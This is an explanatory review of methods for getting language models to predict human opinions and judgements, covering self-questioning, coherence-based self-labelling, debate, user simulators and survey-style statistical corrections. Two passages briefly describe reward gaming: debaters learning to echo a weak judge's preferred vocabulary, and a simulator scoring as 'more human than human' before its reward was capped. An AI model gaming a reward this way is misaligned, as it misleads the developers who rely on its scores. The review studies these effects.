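In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) train a model with rewards derived from its own answers. A proposer writes a problem, and a solver answers it several times. The solver earns a reward for answers that match the majority, and the proposer earns one if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. This improved results in multiplication, algebra and programming. A majority vote is a reasonable guide in arithmetic because a problem has only one correct answer, and mistakes tend to produce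 a variety of wrong ones.

Opinion questions are different. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and the model predicts 80%. In each round, the model draws five answers, treats the majority answer as correct, and trains until a single answer is yes as often as the majority of five was.

| | Model's share of yes | Error (points) | Two of its answers agree | Its answer matches a random person's |
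|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20 | 68% | 56% |
| After one round | 94% | 34 | 89% | 59% |
| After two rounds | 99.8% | 40 | 99.6% | 60% |

The error doubles within two rounds, while the model's agreement with itself rises to almost 100%. A developer who watched only that agreement would think training was going well. They wouldn't notice the problem from the other two scores either, because accuracy on individuals rises slightly and the model names the right majority answer throughout. A model that started at 45% would drift towards 0% and get the majority answer wrong too.

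The proposer could make this worse. If it measures difficulty by how much the solver's answers differ, it will tend to select questions on which the model predicts that people are divided, and voting loses the most information on those questions.

Conversations between models can also differ from conversations with people. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.5 handled customer service tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4 to 84.4% when leading AI models played the user. AI assistants make easy customers because they cooperate and state what they want, while real people are often vague or impatient. Like the cooks in Overcooked, an agent that practised only with such partners might come to rely on help that people don't give. With simulators trained on human conversations, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 percentage points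 of its rate with real users.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Self-training replaces the partner with a set of labels. The most influential recent method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The team, mostly from Anthropic, wanted to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. ICM looks for labels that make sense together, because the team theorised that such labels probably reflect one concept the model already has. For example, the model can guess the label on a tenth pair of chatbot replies if the other nine pairs are all labelled in favour of the more accurate reply, but not if the labels are random.

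The search goes as follows:

1. Take a collection of unlabelled items, such as pairs of replies, and label about eight of them at random.
2. Pick another item, show a pretrained model the labelled ones, and give the new item the label that the model finds most likely.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as one label that puts reply A above reply B and another that puts B above A.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

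The occasional acceptance of a worse score helps the search to escape from a bad start. The total score is

U = α Σ log P(label i | item i, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

where α sets the weight of the first term, usually 50. Suppose a set has three labels and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two. The sum of the logarithms is −0.32. If flipping one label lowers its probability to 0.2 and the others' to 0.6, the sum falls to −2.63, so the search prefers the original set. The penalty for contradictions matters because a set in which every label is the same is also easy to predict. Without the penalty, the search almost always ended there on pairs of chatbot replies.

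Wen and colleagues tested ICM on human preferences with Alpaca, a data set in which people had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Llama 3.1 70B predicted the majority choice of four people better after learning from ICM's labels than from the human ones. This may be because each human label came from only one annotator. As with the invented life stories, a model that has learned what people typically prefer can predict a stranger's choice better than another person can.

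The team then trained a reward model on nearly 400,000 comparisons without using any of the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a first reward model on those labels, and used that model to label the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. A chatbot trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons against a chatbot trained with the reward model based on human labels. However, another of Anthropic's reward models judged these comparisons, rather than people.

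ICM is designed to find the best answer, which isn't always the one people would give. In one test, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM was 80% accurate, while people were about 60% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, the model would agree with a person only 56% of the time, which would make it a poor simulation of their judgements even though it is much better at the task.

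ICM can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the pretrained model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices, because the model doesn't associate mentions of the sun with better poems. ICM could fail in the same way at predicting the judgements of a community whose views rarely appear in writing. It also can't handle long texts, since it has to fit many examples into one prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work, adds that people still have to describe the task, because ICM gives them little control over what the model learns.

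### How much the coherent labels add

Simpler methods achieve much of what ICM does. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed models a few examples with random labels, which alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a point of using correct labels. Most of the improvement on human preferences therefore came from showing the model what the task looked like, and hardly any from learning what people prefer.

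Shrivastava and colleagues also increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy from training on correct labels rose by roughly 10 points, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. We would expect this if self-training brings out existing knowledge and human labels add new knowledge. They did not test ICM at that size. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and a user without human labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

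Coherent labels can also express the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They tested bootstrapping, in which a model's answers in one round become its examples in the next, but they did not test ICM.

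Another of their tests mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to happen. The methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths, whereas a good method would have been confident about the maths and scored the political claims near the middle. This matters for predicting opinion because a model that treats a divisive claim as simply true or false can't also show that people are divided.

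### Tests on surveys and moral judgements

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on opinion surveys, though it uses self-training, with no opponent or partner. ICM labelled whether most members of a particular group, such as Brazilians or Republicans, would give a certain answer to a survey question. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B these labels and had it judge similar statements about held-out questions.

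| Examples in the prompt | 13 countries | US political groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| ICM's labels | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| Labels from the real surveys | 71.2% | 81.0% |

The model's own labels were as useful as real survey results, even though some of them were wrong. Replacing them with scrambled labels that were equally accurate overall reduced the benefit, which suggests that consistency between the examples matters. Mahbub and colleagues describe the reduction as about eight points for the countries, but the accuracies they list for each part of the test imply 4.7 points.

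This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The score counts only whether the model picks a group's most common answer, not whether it predicts how many people gave that answer, so the model that drifted from 80% to 100% in the earlier example would lose no points. The held-out questions came from the same surveys as the labelled ones, and those surveys were public before Llama 3.1 was released. Real survey labels improved accuracy by only 7 to 12 points, so the test could show little benefit from human data.

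Democrats and Republicans became easier to predict, but independents did not. ICM assumes that a group's answers to some questions help to predict its answers to others, which is much less true of people who share only a lack of party than of committed partisans. Accuracy also did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. For Nigeria, adding four human answers to the questions where ICM was least certain brought accuracy to 70%, while adding four to randomly chosen questions brought it to only 42%. Mahbub and colleagues ran these comparisons with a single random seed, so the difference could be smaller in general.

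*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) also used self-training, on 2,024 everyday moral judgements from a crowdsourced collection. ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time with each of four models, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. On a second benchmark, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items.

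Alizadeh and colleagues think that utilitarian items are harder because they require weighing consequences. The example they print suggests a simpler reason. The task is to judge which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, and knowing that label barely helps to predict the label for the next pair. The second benchmark also excluded scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so high accuracy there shows that a model can recover a consensus, but not that it can tell how much people disagree.

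### Why coherence can help, and when it can't

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains where the information comes from when a model can improve by training only on its own output. It defines coherence as the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. For two questions, this is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The paper shows that ICM and bootstrapping approximately maximise coherence, and that an idealised form of debate maximises it exactly.

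The pretrained model replaces the human labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that prefer simpler sets of answers, using the prior closest to the process that produced the true answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. A pretrained model is the closest prior available because it has learned from so much text. The theorem also shows why self-training can fail when the pretrained model is wrong about how a group thinks. The most coherent set of answers will then reflect the same error.

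Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the most accurate. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a group opposing two policies, 30% to it supporting both, 25% to it supporting only the first, and 5% to it supporting only the second. The most coherent answer is that the group opposes both, but there is a 55% chance that it supports the first. Choosing the more likely answer to each question separately would get 1.2 of the two right on average, compared with 1.1 for the coherent answer. Coherence can still help in practice, because a model given one question alone often fails to use the information it has about the group.

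### Judges trained on their own comparisons

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained a reward model on comparisons made by a rule of thumb instead of by people. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes better replies than a smaller model with fewer. For each request, they collected five replies from different set-ups, ranked them by this rule, and filtered out pairs that looked unreliable, which left 13,000 comparisons.

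The resulting reward model was about 90% as accurate as a fully supervised one on a set of human preferences. The 90% figure makes the two models look closer than they are, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If the supervised model scored 70%, the resulting model would score 63%, which is 13 points above guessing, compared with 20 for the supervised model.

Kim and colleagues also used a cooperative form of strict self-play. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model wrote conversations, one as the user and the other as the assistant, and the reward model picked the best of four replies at each turn. A smaller model then learned from about 20,000 of these conversations. The reward model's scores still came from the rule of thumb about larger models, not from the self-play.

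Later judges learned from their own verdicts over several rounds. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Tianlu Wang and colleagues at Meta paired a good reply to each request with a worse one, written to answer a slightly different request. The judge explained which reply was better, and the researchers trained it on the explanations that reached the right verdict. Its score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 without training on any human preferences.

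In both methods, the researchers know which reply should win because of how they made the pair. This works for faults they can create on purpose, such as answering the wrong question. They have no such label for a reply that answers the right question in a way some people find preachy and others find thoughtful. The judge could learn to spot these deliberate faults perfectly without learning anything about that disagreement.

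### Simulators trained to pass for people

Other methods use reinforcement learning to train a model on a score for how closely it resembles people. They aren't self-play, since another model gives the score and most of them need examples of human behaviour. But they show the effect of training with the score that self-play lacks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, based theirs on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. An LLM judge reads a user's past messages and two possible next messages, one by the user and one by the simulator. It gives a score s from 1 (surely the other message is the user's) to 7 (surely the simulator's message is). The reward is

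r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 prevents the simulator from earning more by seeming more human than the person, which happened in early experiments.

Human judges compared messages from an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with real ones. In chats, they picked the model's message as the human one 57% of the time, up from 49% before the reinforcement learning. In Reddit discussions, they did so 50% of the time, up from 41%. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the chat result suggests that the simulator still exaggerated something people associate with human writing, despite the cap.

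A simulator can sound like a person without expressing that person's opinions. On another set of conversations that it hadn't trained on, the simulator's messages scored 0.32 out of 1 for matching the content of what the user had said. This was up from 0.18, but a message in the right style could still easily make the wrong point. The judge also sees only one real message at a time, so it can't reward a simulator for correctly predicting the share of people on each side of a question.

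A model can learn little from a single score about what to change. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a judge write comments as well as give a score, for example that a simulated customer is too polite. The model tries again with the comments in its prompt, and training rewards the better attempts so that it eventually needs no comments. Over ten tasks, its average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726, or 36%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.678, so the comments account for about a quarter of the gain.

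None of the ten tasks is an opinion survey. The closest is predicting which decision a character in a novel made, given the character's history and situation. The share of correct answers rose from 67% to 80% with written comments, but only to 69% without them. This is a real improvement in predicting choices, although novelists usually give their characters clearer motives than survey respondents have.

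### Better style, unchanged judgement

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) separates the two abilities most clearly. Its system simulates people using a conversational search engine. One part writes the user's messages, and another judges whether the results are relevant. A loop proposes changes to either part and keeps those that do at least as well on held-out examples.

The researchers measured style by training a classifier to distinguish simulated messages from real ones. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. The AUC is 1 if the classifier always succeeds and 0.5 if it can only guess.

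| Simulated user | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best improved prompt | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained further against the classifier | 0.42 to 0.50 |

Fine-tuning solved the problem that prompting could not. The last two rows show that the improvement came from training on the human messages. Four further rounds of training on the model's own messages, chosen for how well they fooled the classifier, made no clear difference.

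The default simulator made a search engine look better than it was because it wrote longer queries than real users, whose short queries often return nothing useful. Fine-tuning made the simulator's messages more realistic and almost removed this error.

The loop found no acceptable change to the instructions for judging relevance. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the model was already a competent judge. Its rankings of search systems had a correlation with human assessors' rankings of 0.91 in two of three years, but only 0.66 in the other. The lower figure leaves room for improvement, and 12 systems may have been too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance. The researchers also changed only the judge's instructions, so retraining the judge might still help. But the result shows that a simulator can become almost indistinguishable from a person in conversation without its judgements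 changing.

### Debate and reflective judgement

Debate between two copies of a model is the most promising form of strict self-play for improving judgements about values. To win, a debater has to find arguments its opponent can't answer, including ones that most survey respondents would never think of. The judge's verdict should therefore be closer to what people would say after hearing both sides than to what they say now.

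This could make debate look harmful when researchers test predictions against a survey. Suppose 65% of people surveyed would let delivery robots use the pavement, but only 45% still would after hearing from wheelchair users and shopkeepers. A model predicts 62% without a debate and 48% after one. The debate has reduced the model's error in predicting people's informed view from 17 points to 3, but a researcher who had only the survey would see the error rise from 3 points to 17.

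Qiu and colleagues compare coherence optimisation to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Survey answers often conflict. Many people, for example, want both lower taxes and more spending on every public service. A model trained for coherence would remove that conflict and so mispredict the survey. It might correctly predict what people would say once they had noticed the conflict, but they could resolve it coherently either by accepting higher taxes or by giving up some services. Unless someone asks them which they would choose, the prediction will depend on the pretrained model's own leanings.

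There is some evidence that training models to debate helps judges answer questions of fact. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue about long stories that the judge couldn't read in full. LLM judges answered questions about the stories more accurately after debates between the trained models. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent had no such benefit, so the gain seems to come from an opponent pointing out weak arguments. However, the debaters could quote from stories that contained the correct answers, and questions of value have no equivalent source.

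On a question of value, self-play can improve the prediction only if the judge responds to arguments as people do. The models that judged replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView did little better than chance and favoured replies that reused the poster's vocabulary. Debaters trained against such a judge would learn to repeat the poster's vocabulary. This is the same overoptimisation that occurs when models are trained against a reward model, and more self-play would make it worse.

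### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language model by strict self-play and then measured whether this improved its predictions of human judgements on held-out questions. The experiments on games come closest in method, and those by Mahbub and colleagues come closest in subject.

Researchers could run the experiment by writing questions on subjects that arose after a model's training cut-off and recording its predictions before and after self-play. One group of people would answer straight away, and another after discussing the questions. The score should be the distance between the predicted and actual shares of answers, because a score based only on the most common answer would miss predicted shares drifting towards 100%.

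As a control, a second copy of the model should be given the same questions with random labels, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that familiarity with a task can account for most of an apparent gain. If self-play brought predictions closer to both groups of people than the control's predictions, it would have brought out knowledge the model already had. If it brought them closer only to the group that had discussed the questions, that would support the case for debate. If the copies only agreed with each other more, self-play would have made the model more confident but not more accurate.

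## Checking and correcting simulations with a small human sample

Finding out how far a prediction is from what people would say about a new question requires asking people, since neither fine-tuning nor self-play shows the difference. Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting simulations with human data, and a fairly small sample can be enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the standard method. A researcher simulates a large number of people and averages their answers. The researcher also questions a small random sample of real people, simulates each of them too, and uses the average gap between the real and simulated answers to correct the large simulated average:

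estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − f(X_j))

Here f is the simulated answer, Y is the real one, and X describes the person. N people have only simulated answers, and n people have both.

The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, even if the model answers at random. If the model overstates support by 20 points, the first term is 20 points too high, and the second term subtracts 20 points. Survey statisticians used this "difference estimator" long before language models existed.

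The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Simulated answers are easy to generate, so N can be large enough to make the first term tiny. Precision then depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. The correction removes any error that is the same for everyone, but in debate training those are the errors that cause harm.

The method requires both groups to come from the same population, and the model must not have seen the real answers. If the large group contains more city dwellers than the small one, the two simulated averages will differ for that reason and the correction will be wrong. The method also treats the human answers as correct, so it can't remove bias caused by who agreed to take the survey.

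### A worked example

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated respondents say yes to a question. A random sample of 200 real people also answers it, and the researcher simulates each person's answer.

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 101 | 9 | 110 |
| Real no | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

55% of the real people say yes, compared with 63% of their simulations. The corrected estimate is 62 + (55 − 63) = 54%.

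The real and simulated answers disagree for 34 people, or 17%. The variance of the gap is 0.17 − 0.08² = 0.164, so the standard error is

√(0.164/200 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The 200 people alone would give 3.5 points, and it would take almost 300 people to reach 2.9 without a model. The simulation has therefore saved nearly 100 interviews. Simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would barely help, because the standard error would still be about 2.9 points.

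The corrected 95% interval runs from 48% to 60%. Treating the 10,000 simulated answers as real would have given an interval of 61% to 63%, which is much narrower but probably excludes the true value.

### How much weight to give the model

The example assumes a good simulation, whose answers correlate with people's at 0.66. For the Columbia digital twins, the correlation was only about 0.2. With a weak simulation, the full correction adds more noise than it removes. The remedy is to multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 means ignoring the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to human ratings of AI output, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

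If real and simulated answers have equal variance and correlation ρ, the full correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), and the best λ multiplies it by 1 − ρ². The table shows the resulting effective size of a sample of 200 people, assuming a very large number of simulated answers.

| Correlation | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 313 |
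| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |

With a correlation of 0.2, giving the model full weight wastes 75 interviews, and giving it the best weight saves 8.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on three survey questions, about how much people had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four small models, including GPT-4o mini, simulated the respondents, and the researchers used 100 human answers to correct each result.

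| Basis of the simulation | Error before correction | Error after | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | 4% |
| Persona written from past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey's earlier waves | 35% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86% | 3.5% | 1% |

The errors are percentages of the true average. The fall from 86% to 3.5% came almost entirely from adding the 100 people's answers. The best λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mostly on those answers. The last column shows what the models added. On average, 100 people plus a model gave estimates as accurate as 101 to 107 people would alone, and the best result on any question was equivalent to 114 people. With λ fixed at 1, the combination was only as accurate as 57 to 68 people. Newer models might add more.

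Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers to the food question between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. It averaged about 1.2% when they used 200 or fewer for fine-tuning and 3.0% when they used 600 or more. The same answers can't be used for both purposes, because a model fits the answers it trained on unusually well and a correction based on them would be too small.

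Someone who needs only one average probably shouldn't use new answers for fine-tuning. Using 200 of 1,000 answers this way leaves 800 for estimating the average, so the simulation would have to increase the effective sample size by 25% to make up the loss. The largest gain for any model in the study was 18%. Fine-tuning makes more sense with answers left over from earlier surveys, or for a model that will be used for many questions.

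Correcting the overall average can make a subgroup's error larger. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers to match the corrected average, the error fell in six of seven subgroups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Individual answers may also still be wrong, so an AI developer can use this method to correct a chatbot's average rating, but not the scores of individual replies that training uses as rewards.

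### Correcting experiments

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed a "mixed subjects design" for experiments, in which human participants provide the reference answers and simulated ones add precision. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives several estimators of this kind for treatment effects. One uses the fact that a model, unlike a real participant, can answer as the same person both with and without the treatment. The researcher averages the difference between these two answers over the simulated people, then corrects each condition using the real participants' answers. If simulated people who score high in one condition also tend to score high in the other, much of the variation between them cancels out.

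*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) gives an artificial example in which adding predictions for 1,000 simulated people to data from 200 real participants cut the standard error from 0.133 to 0.096. That is equivalent to having almost twice as many participants. In another example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan recruits 970 people and simulates 7,500, so 97% of the budget goes to human answers.

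The predictions in these examples correlate with the real answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 because the code generates them that way. Real digital twins did much worse in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 simulated 600 people in each of two experiments on default options, using their answers to 500 earlier questions. The correlations were 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. Correcting at full weight raised the variance by 36% and 8% respectively, while an ordinary regression that included the prediction as another variable lowered it by 2% and 14%. Regression estimates the weight from the data, so it gives a useless prediction a weight near zero.

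Arbour and colleagues also used uncorrected answers from the twins to fill in how each person would have answered in the other condition. The estimated effects were −28 and −20 percentage points, while the human data gave +4 and +25.

### Questions that nobody has answered yet

All these corrections need human answers to the new question. Without them, a researcher has to assume that the model's error on that question resembles its errors on old ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) formalizes this assumption, requiring roughly that the new question be like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. If this holds, the researcher can widen the simulated interval based on the size of past errors.

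Suppose the simulated average was within 12 points of the human one on 90% of past questions. Widening the earlier example's interval of 61% to 63% by 12 points on each side gives 49% to 75%. This should contain the true figure at least 85% of the time, because the original interval fails 5% of the time and the 12-point allowance is too small 10% of the time. A random sample of about 30 people would give an interval of the same width. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on how warmly Americans feel towards various groups, using the previous survey wave as the past questions. The original simulated intervals were too narrow and missed the true averages, but the widened ones contained them at the intended rate.

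In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) limit the number of simulated answers so that the resulting confidence intervals are not too narrow. They choose the largest number at which the intervals still contain the human result on most past questions. This number also indicates how many human respondents would provide as much information as the model.

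*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how many human respondents current models are worth, counting a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of r randomly chosen people. Sixteen models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents each on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training. Twelve models were worth 5 to 14 raters each at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

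Their results also show that errors carry over most between closely related questions. When the prompt included the real results of about half the questions in a survey, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for the other half were worth about 50 respondents, up from 31. The gain was largest, from 23 to 125, where the prompt included a closely related question, such as the popularity of another politician. On questions without a close match in the prompt, the four models that gained most improved by 28 to 41%. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Part of the benefit may come from quirks of the sample that all questions in one survey share.

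The assumption is reasonable for a new item in a familiar series, but weak for a subject that nobody has polled. It fails when questions are chosen for their difficulty, as trained debaters would choose them when looking for a judge's weak spots.

### Designing an audit

An AI developer with 10,000 simulated verdicts on chatbot replies can have people check a few hundred. Some of these should be a random sample, because only random checks can measure errors that nobody expected. Large errors tend to be concentrated in a few places. In Bang and colleagues' older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A random check of 20 questions has an 88% chance of including at least one from that tenth.

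The developer can add checks where errors seem likely, for instance where two models disagree or the subject is unusual, but must then weight the results. Suppose people check 200 verdicts of each kind:

| | Verdicts | Checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 1,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Models agree | 9,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) |

People found errors in 70 of the 400 verdicts they checked (17.5%), but the estimate for all 10,000 verdicts is 750 errors (7.5%). An estimated 300 of these are in verdicts on which the models disagree and 450 are in verdicts on which they agree, so a developer who checked only disagreements would miss most of the errors.

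Language models share many errors, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Disagreement may still help to find some errors, but changing the weights on the two strongest models according to how much they disagreed did not improve the estimates.

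Past human answers can be a better guide to how many people to ask each question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on earlier surveys to predict from a question's wording how much variance would remain after the best correction. If questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of people for each should be proportional to the square root of that variance, so a question with four times the variance gets twice as many people. Correcting the simulations and allocating people this way lowered the squared error by 11.4% in one data set and 10.5% in another, compared with asking equal numbers and ignoring the simulations. Correction without reallocation lowered it by 3.6% and 1.5%. The best correction gave the simulation zero weight for 26 of 68 questions in the first data set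 and 40 of 133 in the second. A bad prediction of the variance wastes interviews but does not bias the results.

Skipping some questions altogether is riskier. Bang and colleagues compared two ways to use an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's predictions was as accurate as interviewing 81 people per question. Asking 100 people half of the questions, and using their answers to help the model predict the rest, was as accurate as interviewing 72.

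The developer can also use the random checks to test whether the model's confidence helps to find errors, by sorting the checked verdicts by confidence and counting the errors in the least confident fifth. If that fifth contains about a fifth of the errors, confidence is useless for choosing what to check, but if it contains half, checking more low-confidence verdicts will find errors faster. The result may differ between tasks. GPT-5's confidence barely predicted its errors on moral scenarios, while newer models' uncertainty about economics experiments was fairly accurate. With only ten errors in the random sample, the developer would need more checks before relying on the result.

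A chatbot's replies change during training, so the developer has to repeat the checks on new replies, including those the judge scored highest. If the developer wants considered judgements instead of first reactions, the people checking the replies also need time to think and discuss.
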